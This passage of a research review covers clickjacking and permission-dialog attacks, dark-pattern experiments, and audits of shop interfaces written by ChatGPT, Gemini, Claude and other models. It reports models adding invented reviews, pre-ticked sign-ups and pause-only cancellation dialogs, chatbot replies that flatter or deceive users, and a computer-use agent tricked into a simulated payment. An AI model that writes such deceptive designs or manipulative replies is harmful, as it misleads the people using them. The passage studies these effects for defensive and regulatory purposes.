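Of the possible remedies, the researchers found only one that gave strong protection: asking for a second click in a place the user can't predict. The extra click annoys users, and at the time Facebook asked for one only when it already suspected fraud. Phones are harder to protect because they have no pointer, which on a computer gives a rough idea of where the user is looking. Software could try to judge whether a person had noticed a button, but it would have to model the limits of human perception quite precisely.

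In a later W3C draft, *User Interface Security and the Visibility API*, Kaminsky, Huang and Maone (2016) dropped the comparison of pictures because reading pixels back from graphics hardware is slow. Instead, they had the browser draw the protected frame above anything that might cover it. They warned developers that no browser could guarantee perfect protection against attacks on people's perception. Hill (2017), one of the original editors, later proposed stopping work on the draft because no one who might implement it had shown interest. In 2019 Chrome added a narrower feature that lets framed content detect when something covers it.

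### Hurried clicks on the browser's own dialogs

A browser's request for camera access should be much harder to exploit than a Like button, because the browser draws the dialog, the wording is accurate, and a web page can't change it. In *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) tested whether people who are clicking quickly still read the dialog. They first examined 14 browsers and found that only desktop Firefox and Chrome waited briefly before accepting a click on such a dialog.

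In one experiment, 120 students with no expertise in information security played a game that rewarded fast clicking. They believed the test measured their speed. During play, the game asked for camera access, and the browser's dialog appeared where they were clicking. On Chrome for Android, 38 of 40 students pressed "Allow" (95%). In Safari on a desktop computer, 29 of 40 did (72%). In desktop Chrome, which had the short delay, 19 of 40 did (47%).

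The Safari result overstates how alert people were. Seven of the 11 who escaped did so only because their pointer had drifted off the spot, and the other four stopped when the dialog appeared. In desktop Chrome, all 21 who escaped had noticed the request.

Hazhirpasand and colleagues credit Chrome's delay with reducing the chance of fooling users by 52%, but that figure is the share of people in the Chrome group who were not fooled. About a third fewer people were fooled in Chrome than in Safari. The delay may not account for all of that difference, because the two browsers also place their dialogs differently and give them different buttons.

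A delay would not have helped participants who didn't know what they were allowing, and an accurate label helps only people who read it and understand it. Nine of the 19 people tricked in desktop Chrome realized that they had pressed "Allow" but didn't know what they had allowed. Only eight of the 120 participants knew how to take the permission back.

After the researchers reported the problem, Google changed desktop Chrome so that if the dialog appears while somebody is clicking rapidly, the browser ignores every click until the person has paused for a second. The Android version, on which nearly everyone had been tricked, still had no such protection when the paper appeared.

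### Phones, headsets and AI agents

More recent work has found similar weaknesses outside the desktop browser. In *TapTrap* (2025), Beer, Squarcina and colleagues studied an attack on Android phones that gets people to tap things they don't see during an animated change of screen. They found that 76.3% of the apps they analysed were vulnerable, but found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. All 20 participants in their user study missed at least one version of it. They also note that the weakness affected web permissions in Firefox before version 136.

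Users have even less basis for recognizing a disguised control in virtual reality, because they have had little time to learn what a normal button there looks like. In *Illusion Worlds* (2025), a study of social virtual reality, 25 of the 30 participants didn't notice that they were using a substitute button that looked and responded like the original. None noticed a transparent object that intercepted their input.

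AI agents that operate a computer for someone can make the same mistake. In a case study in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator agent clicked a button labelled "Enter the blog" and triggered a simulated payment.

### When one author controls both the label and the action

In the web experiments, the attacker tricked people into pressing a genuine control. The Like button had the right label and did what it normally does. A defence such as InContext makes sure that people see the control before they press it.

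The cancellation dialog with swapped labels hides no correctly labeled control for a defense to reveal. Suppose the company marks both buttons as sensitive and the browser applies InContext. The screenshot shows "Cancel membership" on the button that only closes the dialog. The image of that button drawn alone shows the same words, so the two match (s = d) and the browser delivers the click. Defenses against fake pointers and rushed clicks don't help, because the pointer is real and the customer has unlimited time to read. Frame restrictions don't help either, because the dialog is on the company's own page.

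*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) includes a simple example of a disguised control, a picture of a scrollbar that is really a link. A reader who tries to scroll down the email opens a website of the sender's choosing. The sender decides both what the scrollbar looks like and what it does, and a generated page's author has the same control over that page. Frame restrictions have a related limit when a phishing attacker lays a fake login form over a company's real website. Kopriva explains that the restriction hides the real website but leaves the fake form on the screen.

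This difference also limits what we can infer about generated interfaces from the success rates. Clickjacking mostly catches people who don't look properly, so an extra quarter of a second can protect nearly everyone. When labels are swapped, the customers who read most carefully are the most certain to press the wrong button. Experiments on dark patterns are a better comparison because the company usually designs the whole dialog.

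The findings about timing apply more directly because an A2UI agent can update a button's text while the button is on screen. The label could change just as someone presses it, even if nobody planned a trick. An application could use the 2012 remedy of briefly ignoring clicks on an important button after any change to it.

Haste is also a risk in the games that chatbots now generate. An application that shows a game in a sandboxed frame may ask the player to confirm a request from that frame, such as one to end a membership. If the confirmation appears while the player is clicking fast, it could fail as the camera dialogs did, even though the application wrote it and it is accurate. A pause like the one in desktop Chrome would be a sensible precaution.

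The company also cannot find these mistakes just by looking at its click records. Akhawe and colleagues point out that a hijacked click looks like a legitimate action to the server that receives it. So does a click on a button with a false label. The company records that the customer chose to keep their membership, and has no obvious reason to doubt it until they complain about the next payment.

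## Experiments on dark patterns

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and collected examples on a website subtitled "User Interfaces Designed to Trick People". His definition, which *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) repeats, covers tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something or signing up. Researchers have since extended the term to designs that pressure people or wear them out, even when they know what they are clicking.

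### Five strategies

As the term spread, researchers and regulators drew up competing lists of dark patterns. In 2024 Colin Gray, a design researcher at Indiana University, and colleagues merged ten of these lists into an ontology, a classification with standard definitions at three levels of detail. The top level has five strategies, whose definitions *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) quotes. In simpler words, with an everyday example of each, they are:

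| Strategy | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Makes some actions more prominent than others, so that users are confused or overlook an option | A cookie banner has a bright "Accept" button and a pale "Decline" |
| Forced action | Makes users do something extra before they can continue | A shop won't sell socks to anyone without an account |
| Social engineering | Uses mental shortcuts and social norms to make one choice likelier | A hotel site announces that 12 people are looking at the same room |
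| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change the decision | A ticket site adds a service fee on the last page |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A gym takes sign-ups online but cancellations only by letter |

The cancellation dialog with swapped labels fits two categories in this scheme. It is an example of "feedforward ambiguity", a kind of interface interference that *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, summarizes as a mismatch between an interface's cues and its outcomes. It is also an example of "bait and switch", a kind of sneaking in which a choice leads to something the user didn't expect or want. The sock shop, however, misleads nobody, because its customers know they have to register.

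Many definitions also require intent. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* uses intent to separate deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs by people who didn't know better. But experiment participants respond to what is on the screen, whatever its origin, so results from human-made dialogs should carry over reasonably well to generated dialogs with the same design.

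### Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) showed that dark patterns are common on shopping websites. That doesn't prove they are effective, as Strahilevitz (2022), a law professor at the University of Chicago, told California's privacy regulator, though companies would presumably drop them if they didn't work. Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments on the question. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), they recruited large samples of American adults and weighted them to match the online population in age, race, gender, region and education.

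Participants in the first study answered questions for about ten minutes. The researchers then told them they had been signed up for identity-theft protection, which would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee unless they declined. The researchers also claimed to have worked out each person's postal address for the bills. Nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

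The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild condition, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", so refusing took more steps. In the aggressive condition, people who kept refusing also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft. They then had to answer "Yes" or "No, cancel" when asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline. Pressing "No, cancel" accepted the service.

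In the control group, 11.3% of participants accepted. The mild design raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive one to 41.9%. The aggressive design also made many people angry, while the mild one did not, so a company might well prefer the mild one.

These effects are large, but each condition combined several techniques, so the first study can't show how much each one contributed. The second study tested techniques separately. Hidden information and trick questions, the two techniques most likely to cause a false belief, worked particularly well, as did obstruction. Loaded language and claims about what other people do worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act now didn't increase acceptance.

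Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that a higher price didn't deter people once an interface used dark patterns. They took this as evidence that design matters more than price. Zac, Huang and colleagues suggest instead, in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025), that participants may not have believed they would have to pay. If so, the acceptance rates may overstate how often people spending their own money would accept the same offers.

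### Cookie banners

Researchers can test cookie banners, which ask visitors for permission to track them, on people who are using real websites. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the banner on a German shopping site and recorded how 82,890 visitors behaved.

The first experiment showed visitors an otherwise identical consent banner in different positions on the screen. In the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar at the top. The corner banner was more likely to cover the text people had come to read. In a small follow-up survey, six people, all of whom had seen the banner at the bottom or on the left, said they had clicked because it was in the way, so their clicks are weak evidence of what they thought of tracking. A second experiment varied the choices and found that highlighted buttons and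 pre-ticked boxes had a large effect on what visitors agreed to.

However, the position of a consent notice doesn't always matter. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy rules, cites a later study of mostly American participants that found no significant effect. Usage data in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) show more refusals for a pop-up in the corner than for a bar along the bottom, but only on desktop computers. On phones, both designs cover much of the screen. The paper suggests that people found the pop-up annoying and closed it with the "X", so some of the extra refusals may only be attempts to dismiss it.

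Whether the first screen offers a way to refuse matters more. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that only 12.6% of the sites they examined displayed "accept all" and "reject all" on the same page. In an experiment with 40 people, removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but *SoK* puts the effect at 20 to 30 points across studies and ranks it as the largest of any change to a banner. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to change the banners people saw during normal browsing. They also found that hiding the options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and that purely visual changes had smaller effects.

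Requiring an extra click to refuse can raise consent rates in two ways. Some people know they can refuse under "Settings" but don't think it is worth the trouble. Others see a single button and conclude that they have no choice, like the customer in the first section whose dialog offers only "Pause for three months" and "Keep membership". Only the second group has a false belief, and consent rates don't show how large that group is.

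Dark patterns had no clear effect in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which 228 people in Britain were asked to judge the design of eight news sites. Each site first displayed a cookie banner. The banners combined a preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button and a "Manage options" button in place of "Do Not Agree". Participants agreed in 93.8% of cases, and only 4% of them ever varied their answer.

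A dark pattern can make little difference when nearly everyone agrees anyway. The estimates were also very imprecise. For the "Manage options" button, the data were compatible with anything from halving the odds of agreement to multiplying them by about 18. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people agree out of habit than that they are immune to dark patterns.

Graßl and colleagues then reversed the designs to favour refusal, which they called "bright patterns", and tested them on 255 new participants. Agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of a refusal, and moving "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour again made no clear difference. Many people who would normally have agreed refused when the design pushed them to, so design still influenced people who were in the habit of agreeing.

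### Newer experiments

Zac and colleagues tried to make the cost more believable. They asked people in Britain to evaluate the website of BeanStocks, a fictional investment product, and then showed them a pop-up offering the product for at least £10. Anyone who accepted went to a payment page, where they had to choose an amount or cancel. The final sample had 2,252 people.

The control group saw a green "Proceed to payment" button and a red "Reject" button. A second group saw "Reject" in light grey (false hierarchy), a third saw wording meant to make them feel guilty about refusing (confirmshaming), and a fourth saw a design that made the offer harder to get out of (a "roach motel"). Together, these designs raised the share of people who accepted the offer and the share who went on to choose an amount. The grey button had the strongest effect. The effects of the other two weakened on the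 payment page, where people had a chance to reconsider.

The grey button had a strong effect, whereas colour made no clear difference in Graßl and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the designs differed. Graßl and colleagues made one button blue, while Zac and colleagues faded the other, which they note can make an option look unavailable. People also have habits with cookie banners that they don't have with an unfamiliar investment. Nobody asked the BeanStocks participants whether they thought the grey button was disabled, so the results don't show which of them it misled and which it only steered.

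Zac and colleagues also included a trick question, but they left it out of the analysis because recordings of the sessions showed a technical fault in it. The trick question was probably the condition closest to a dialog with false labels.

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Zac and colleagues found no such link with education or income, and only some evidence that older people were more susceptible. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) report that links between susceptibility and personal characteristics are uncommon across experiments. They also found broad agreement that dark patterns change behaviour, but the size of the effect varies so widely that no single figure, including Luguri and Strahilevitz's near-quadrupling, can be taken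 as typical.

### Whether noticing a dark pattern helps

Education might be enough of a remedy for dark patterns if people could spot and resist them. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) tested whether people can spot them by giving participants a list of 69 types and asking them to find examples on four social networks. Participants found 31 of the types. Interface interference was the easiest to recognize, with 58 sightings, and obstruction was seen 47 times. Some of the other 38 types may have been absent from those sites rather than missed. Participants also had a list and a reason to look, both of which someone trying to cancel a membership usually lacks.

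Recognizing dark patterns doesn't necessarily help people resist them. Marshini Chetty, Strahilevitz and the law professor Matthew Kugler asked people to adjust a video-streaming site's settings to protect their privacy as much as possible, according to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*. Dark patterns still got many of them to give up information, even though they understood the goal. Schaffner and colleagues likewise report that outside interventions have mostly failed to reduce the effects of dark patterns.

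These results make sense for obstruction, because knowing that a company has made cancellation tedious doesn't make it less tedious. They make less sense for false labels, since a customer who knows that two labels are swapped can press the other button. But the customer has to discover the swap first, and a general warning to be careful doesn't identify which buttons are mislabeled.

### Manipulative language in chatbot replies

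A chatbot can also steer people with the text around a button. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how people perceive manipulative language in chatbot replies. It counts manipulation as a dark pattern even if no developer intended it, because outsiders often can't tell whether a model's behaviour was planned.

In one study, researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 short scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. In each scenario, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same request and said whether either seemed manipulative or deceptive. The researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that one of the replies contained a dark pattern.

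Participants easily noticed replies that broke a strong social norm or tried to sell something. Thirty-one of the 34 objected to unrequested product recommendations, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed needless length, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. People tended to miss behaviour they considered normal for a chatbot, and some were concentrating on whether it had answered the question. One participant found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and felt deceived only after reading a more careful reply.

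Shi and colleagues report an overall recognition rate of 82.9% (310 of 374 comparisons). They also report that participants recognized an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). The higher figure may include patterns that people recognized only after the interviewer defined them. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a neutral reply for comparison or asks whether something feels manipulative.

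Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases, even after recognizing the manipulation. Some enjoyed the flattery without quite believing it. One said that the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". This participant was not deceived about what the chatbot was doing and perhaps was not harmed by it.

The study measured opinions about written scenarios, so it can't show how often such language changes what people do. But it suggests a risk for generated interfaces. If a chatbot warmly recommends "Keep membership" just above the button, many users may read the recommendation as ordinary politeness.

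### Separating persuasion, friction and deception

Most of these experiments measure choices, but a changed choice doesn't prove that anyone had a false belief. A company's records would show the same continued membership whether a customer stayed because a dialog reminded them of a forgotten benefit (persuasion), because cancelling took six screens (friction), or because they thought they had already cancelled (deception).

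Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of dark patterns includes designs that confuse users, make it hard for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them into an action. The limit of acceptable persuasion is a matter of judgment. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) argues that an open request for a donation is not a dark pattern, even if it makes the user feel ashamed, because its purpose is obvious. By that standard, "We'd be sorry to lose you" is fine in a dialog, but an invented claim that most members regret leaving would not be, because it persuades with a falsehood even if both buttons are labeled accurately.

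Choice rates can also miss deception entirely. Suppose a share w of customers want to leave, and everyone reads the labels and presses the button that matches their wish. With the plain dialog, a share w of memberships end. With the labels swapped, the people who wanted to stay are the ones who leave, so the share that end is 1 − w. The difference is

(1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w.

If half the customers want to leave and the false labels give every customer the opposite of what they want, half still leave. Comparing only the totals would therefore show no effect from the labels.

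One way researchers deal with this is to establish what people want before they choose. The streaming experiment gave everyone the same goal. In a 2022 European Commission experiment that Zac and colleagues describe, participants earned points if the entertainment package they chose matched their stated preferences. Either method would catch the swapped labels, but neither separates deception from friction, since a person may fail to reach a goal because they misunderstood a button or because they gave up.

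Another way to tell whether people were misled is to give them a chance to cancel, as the BeanStocks payment page did. People who accepted by accident can cancel, but so can people who understood the offer and then changed their minds, so the number who cancel is at most a rough guide to how many were misled.

The most direct method is to ask people what they think they did. Graßl and colleagues asked participants to recall their answer to each banner, and participants were wrong in 2.6% of cases in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. These figures are hard to compare because the questions came after all eight websites, and someone who always agreed could answer correctly without remembering each banner. The increase might still mean that the bright patterns caused mistakes, for example by leading people to refuse when they thought they had agreed.

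Some researchers would object that this puts too much weight on false beliefs. Graßl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers manipulation objectionable when it serves the manipulator's interests and undermines the other person's ability to deliberate. A six-screen cancellation process might meet both conditions without containing any false statements. That is a good reason to study such designs and perhaps to restrict them, but it doesn't make them misleading, and a check on labels probably wouldn't catch them.

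Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, recommend combining methods from several disciplines to gather evidence on dark patterns. To test an AI-generated cancellation dialog, an experimenter could tell each participant whether to cancel or keep a subscription, record which button they press, and immediately ask whether they expect another payment. Comparing their answers with what the button did would show how often they were wrong, and repeating the test with a plain dialog would provide a baseline.

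## Audits of the interfaces models write

People designed the dialogs in most experiments on dark patterns, so the relevance of those experiments to generated interfaces depends on how often models write similar dialogs. Two research teams asked models to write parts of an online shop and counted the dark patterns in the output, using the ontology that Gray and colleagues published in 2024. A dark pattern can pressure people without deceiving them, so these counts don't measure how often models write misleading interfaces.

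### Shop pages from ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to build a page for an invented shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. They analysed the work of 20 participants. Ten made a product page that showed the shop's own sneaker, "The Schu", next to other brands, and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant first asked for a working page, then asked ChatGPT twice to change it so that more customers would buy the shoe or join the newsletter.

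The researchers kept only sessions with neutral prompts. A neutral prompt could state the shop's goal, such as "We need to get more people to buy our product", but it couldn't mention design elements such as buttons or colours, ask for a specific change such as enlarging something, or use words like "force".

When people simply asked for a shop page, 14 of the 20 first pages contained no dark pattern. After the two requests for more sales or sign-ups, all 20 pages contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. So the finding that every page contained a dark pattern applies to pages made for a business goal.

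ChatGPT's most common additions were discounts (18), unusually prominent products or sign-up boxes (17), customer testimonials (11) and limited-time offers (11). One of the product pages with nine dark patterns started with only a banner that moved up and down. Its final version also had invented reviews, low-stock warnings, and a table that compared an exact price for The Schu with an undefined price range for its rivals. There were also four disguised sign-ups, in which the checkout form included a newsletter box that was already ticked. These are the study's clearest examples of misleading interfaces, because a customer could join the newsletter while believing they had only bought shoes.

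Some of the other labels are harder to judge because the shop didn't exist. One participant pointed out that an invented discount deceives nobody if the shop later honours it. An invented review is worse, because it would deceive users until the shop removed or replaced it.

Krauß and colleagues collected 50 sessions and discarded 30 because participants hadn't finished, seemed to be bots, ignored the instructions or wrote prompts that weren't neutral. Those exclusions make sense for a study of what ChatGPT does without detailed direction, but the remaining 20 sessions can't show how often ordinary users end up with such pages. The researchers also chose the labels by discussion, so they have no measure of how well separate judges would have agreed.

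### What ChatGPT disclosed and what participants noticed

ChatGPT described its methods openly, telling one participant that the new page used "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof (reviews), and discount offers". But it rarely described them as a problem, and 16 of the 20 sessions contained no caution of any kind. The clearest caution in the other four came when ChatGPT suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In another session, it advised replacing the invented reviews with real ones, if the shop had any. According to heise online's *Generated online stores*, Jan Gugenheimer, one of the researchers, was worried that the model didn't mention the possible legal and ethical problems.

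Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. When the researchers then asked directly about its morality, nine rated it positively, five were neutral and six rated it negatively. Only four of the six gave reasons related to deception or pressure, such as fake reviews, needless urgency, or flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline. Another participant mentioned that their page contained invented reviews but still considered it legitimate, so people who notice a deception don't always object to it.

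Most participants thought that whoever wrote the prompts was responsible for the consequences. But they were building a page for an imaginary shop, so they had less reason to worry than an owner with real customers. The study is stronger evidence that people accept such pages from ChatGPT than that they would publish them unchanged.

Krauß and colleagues also gave the prompts from five sessions to two other models. The five final pages contained 5 dark patterns in total with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30 with ChatGPT. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, which kept its total low. ChatGPT's total is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the researchers chose three of the five sessions for having ChatGPT's highest counts. Claude gave the only explicit warning about ethics and the law, in a session where it had just added what it called "aggressive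 tactics". The test suggests that the problem isn't limited to ChatGPT, but its results can't be used to rank the three models.

### An audit of 1,080 components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, sent models fixed prompts instead of recruiting people to write them. (This is not the Chen team that built the interface generator based on state machines.) Chen and Shen's team found dark patterns in over a third of the 312 shop components in their first audit. They later published a larger audit with newer models at CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference.

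The larger audit tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 types of component, including search panels, deal banners and membership cancellation. The prompt asked the model to consider business interests, asked it to follow user-centred design principles, or mentioned neither. The researchers generated six components for each combination of model, component type and prompt, for a total of 1,080.

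The researchers asked for HTML and CSS (the web's styling language) without JavaScript to keep the labelling manageable. The components therefore contained no scripts for an exploit filter to find, and a sanitizer that allowed buttons and styling would have had nothing to remove. But without scripts or a server, the buttons had no real effect, so the audit couldn't test whether their labels matched their actions.

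Four annotators with backgrounds in interaction design labelled the components. They disagreed a lot at first and revised the definitions that caused the most trouble. To measure their agreement, Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement they observed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A component can have several labels, so the researchers measured the disagreement between two sets of labels, A and B, as

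1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one annotator marks a sign-up form for its colour and its missing privacy notice, and another marks only the colour, they share one label out of two, so their disagreement is 0.5. Alpha averaged 0.82, which is high, and the final counts include only labels that at least two annotators gave. This is good evidence that the annotators applied their rules consistently, but it doesn't show that users would misunderstand the components, because the researchers didn't test the components on users.

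Of the 1,080 components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one dark pattern and 330 (30.6%) contained two or more. The prompt made a clear difference:

| Interests in the prompt | Components with a dark pattern (of 360) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 246 | 68.3% |
| None stated | 189 | 52.5% |
| Users | 168 | 46.7% |

The 52.5% is the best estimate for an ordinary request, because a third of the components behind the overall figure came from prompts that favoured the business. Even the ordinary prompt wasn't completely neutral, because it told the model to make the component closely resemble a real shopping site and to write actual text instead of placeholders. A model that follows these instructions has to invent a deal for a deal banner, and may reasonably copy whatever real shops do.

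The type of component mattered far more than the prompt. All 72 deal banners contained a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% each of membership cancellations and account-creation forms. Dark patterns appeared in only 6.9% of order-tracking components and 5.6% of search panels. Any overall rate therefore depends heavily on which components the researchers chose. The result for banners also suggests that the standard was strict, since a request for a banner of current deals is already a request for persuasion.

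The cancellation components are the most relevant to misleading interfaces. Some listed the benefits a member would lose, which may be accurate and useful. Others warned of permanent losses. The most extreme offered "Pause Membership" but no way to cancel, much like the pause-only dialog in the first section.

The differences between models were smaller. DeepSeek-V3 produced dark patterns in 46.3% of its components, GPT-4.1 in 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta in 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.7%. Only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers note that Grok and Gemini were the two reasoning-oriented models and suggest that better reasoning may make a model more capable of deception, but four models that differ in many other ways are too few to support this.

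### How much depends on the labels

Many of the labels are open to dispute. Of the 1,061 dark patterns the annotators recorded, 226 concerned colour, typically a red, orange or green button that encouraged people to act. A red "Buy now" button may attract attention, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what it does.

Another 114 labels were for missing information, mostly in sign-up forms that asked for personal details without a privacy notice. This is a fault if a developer publishes the form as it is. But a component is only part of a page, and many sites link to their privacy policy at the bottom.

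After labelling the first 30 components, the annotators decided that a picture often wasn't enough to judge them by, so the prompt also asked the model to explain its design choices, what would make the component appear, and what users could do with it. A static picture of a sign-in form, for example, doesn't show whether the form blocks the whole page or only takes up a corner. The explanations were particularly important for 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in and 31 cases of "no way back", a new category for windows that people couldn't leave or whose actions they couldn't undo.

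However, these answers describe behaviour that nobody had built. A developer who copied only the HTML would get the form, but not the rule that makes it appear after a minute of browsing and stops users from closing it. The model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of how it made its choices, yet they could affect the label. In an invented example, a red button might be labelled harmless if the model called red cheerful, but manipulative if it wrote that red would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales".

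The published counts make it possible to work out how much of the result would survive if a critic rejected all of these labels. The four groups (colour, missing information, forced registration and no way back) contain 480 labels. There were 603 − 330 = 273 components with exactly one label. In the worst case, 273 of the rejected labels would clear all of those components. The other 207 could clear at most 103 more, because each remaining component has at least two labels. That leaves

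603 − 273 − 103 = 227 components,

or 21% of the 1,080. The true number is probably higher, since the rejected labels are unlikely to be arranged in exactly this way. So dark patterns were common in these components even by a much stricter standard, although 55.8% may be too high.

The 21% isn't a rate of misleading interfaces, because it could include large buttons and messages that make people feel guilty about cancelling, neither of which has to cause a false belief. Some labels do fit the narrower meaning, including 24 for high ratings shown without the number of people who gave them, mostly in product lists. A shopper could easily assume that a five-star rating from two customers came from thousands.

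### The comparison with human-made shops

Chen and colleagues compared their results with *Dark Patterns at Scale*, a 2019 study that looked for dark patterns on about 11,000 shopping websites. After they mapped the older categories onto Gray's ontology, the two sets looked very different:

| Strategy | Generated components | Human-made shops |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 671 | 101 |
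| Forced action | 167 | 6 |
| Social engineering | 149 | 1,654 |
| Sneaking | 37 | 26 |
| Obstruction | 37 | 31 |
| Total | 1,061 | 1,818 |

Researchers concluded that models are more likely than human designers to use visual presentation to steer people, but the method of the 2019 study makes this conclusion doubtful.

The researchers built a program that opened product pages, added items to the cart and tried to continue to checkout. It divided the pages into about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates and used an algorithm to group the remaining 1.3 million pieces by the words they contained. One researcher checked the 10,277 groups for signs of dark patterns and kept 1,768 for closer study.

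The program ignored colour, size and position when grouping text, so it treated a pale grey "Decline" and a bold black "Decline" as duplicates. The researchers recorded 25 cases of visual interference, but only because they noticed them while examining suspicious text. They said their method would miss dark patterns that depend on style. A text search should find messages such as "Only 3 left in stock", and low-stock messages were their most common discovery, with 632 cases.

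The choice of pages also affected the comparison. The program visited product, cart and checkout pages, whereas much of the forced action in the newer audit came from membership and account forms. Excluding JavaScript probably lowered the models' count of social engineering, because countdown timers, of which the older study found 393, normally need a script.

Krauß and colleagues asked for complete pages and allowed scripts, and their results looked more like those for human-made shops. When people asked ChatGPT for a page that would sell more shoes, it used discounts, testimonials and urgent messages. Krauß and colleagues counted 55 cases of social engineering and 36 of interface interference. Chen and colleagues, however, cite the study as another in which interface interference was the most common strategy.

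The two rates can't be compared either. The 2019 study relied on text and found dark patterns on 11.1% of websites, which it reported as a lower bound. The newer audit also considered colours and missing notices, and found dark patterns in 55.8% of components, which are small parts of sites. A fair comparison would have the same annotators label human-made and generated components of the same types, without knowing which were which.

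### Business goals and protective prompts

The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence because the models and component types stayed the same. Adding business interests to the prompt raised the share of components with a dark pattern by 15.8 percentage points. Adding user interests lowered it by 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant. With 360 components per prompt, each difference has a margin of error of roughly seven points. Business interests therefore very probably had a real effect, while user interests could have lowered the rate by as much as 13 points or raised it slightly.

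The business prompt included ordinary goals such as larger orders and returning visitors, but no instruction to deceive. It increased the number of dark patterns from 294 to 504. Interface interference accounted for 175 of the 210 extra cases.

The models' explanations may have inflated this increase. A model given a business prompt is more likely to write that it chose a colour to raise sales, and the annotators used such statements to decide whether a colour was manipulative. Two identical buttons could therefore have received different labels. Even if the annotators weren't told which prompt produced a component, they could often have guessed it from the explanation. Repeating the labelling with the explanations hidden would show how much of the 15.8-point increase came from the designs.

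The user-centred prompt may have had little effect because its advice also suits a company that wants more sales. The prompt called for efficient tasks and highly visible functions, and some models responded with vividly coloured sales banners. A designer can apply usability advice to buying without also making it easy to refuse or leave.

In a second study, the researchers tried more direct instructions. The first told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. The second gave it six rules that defined such patterns, for example against hiding important information. The third listed 12 human values, including privacy, informed consent and autonomy. The researchers tested each instruction on six types of component with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which produced 216 new components. For comparison, they took the matching components from the first study:

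| Instruction | Gemini (of 36) | DeepSeek (of 36) | Both (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | 22 | 17 | 39 (54.2%) |
| User-centred design (first study) | 19 | 22 | 41 (56.9%) |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 17 | 18 | 35 (48.6%) |
| Six rules against deception | 16 | 17 | 33 (45.8%) |
| Twelve human values | 11 | 17 | 28 (38.9%) |

The list of values produced the largest fall, 15.3 percentage points, but the differences between the five instructions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the margin of error for that fall is about 16 points. The whole fall came from Gemini, whose count halved from 22 to 11, while DeepSeek's count was 17 with or without the values. The values may well help with some models, but developers can't assume that they will work with others.

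In the models' explanations, Chen and colleagues found hints of how the values could affect the designs. One model connected the rule about informed consent with its choice of "View Details" instead of "Buy Now" on a product card. The rule about helping users feel calm led to neutral colours and less crowded layouts. This second change is mostly stylistic, and a calm grey dialog can still have false labels. The list also included a rule to protect privacy, so it probably reduced the number of missing privacy notices, which the annotators counted as dark patterns.

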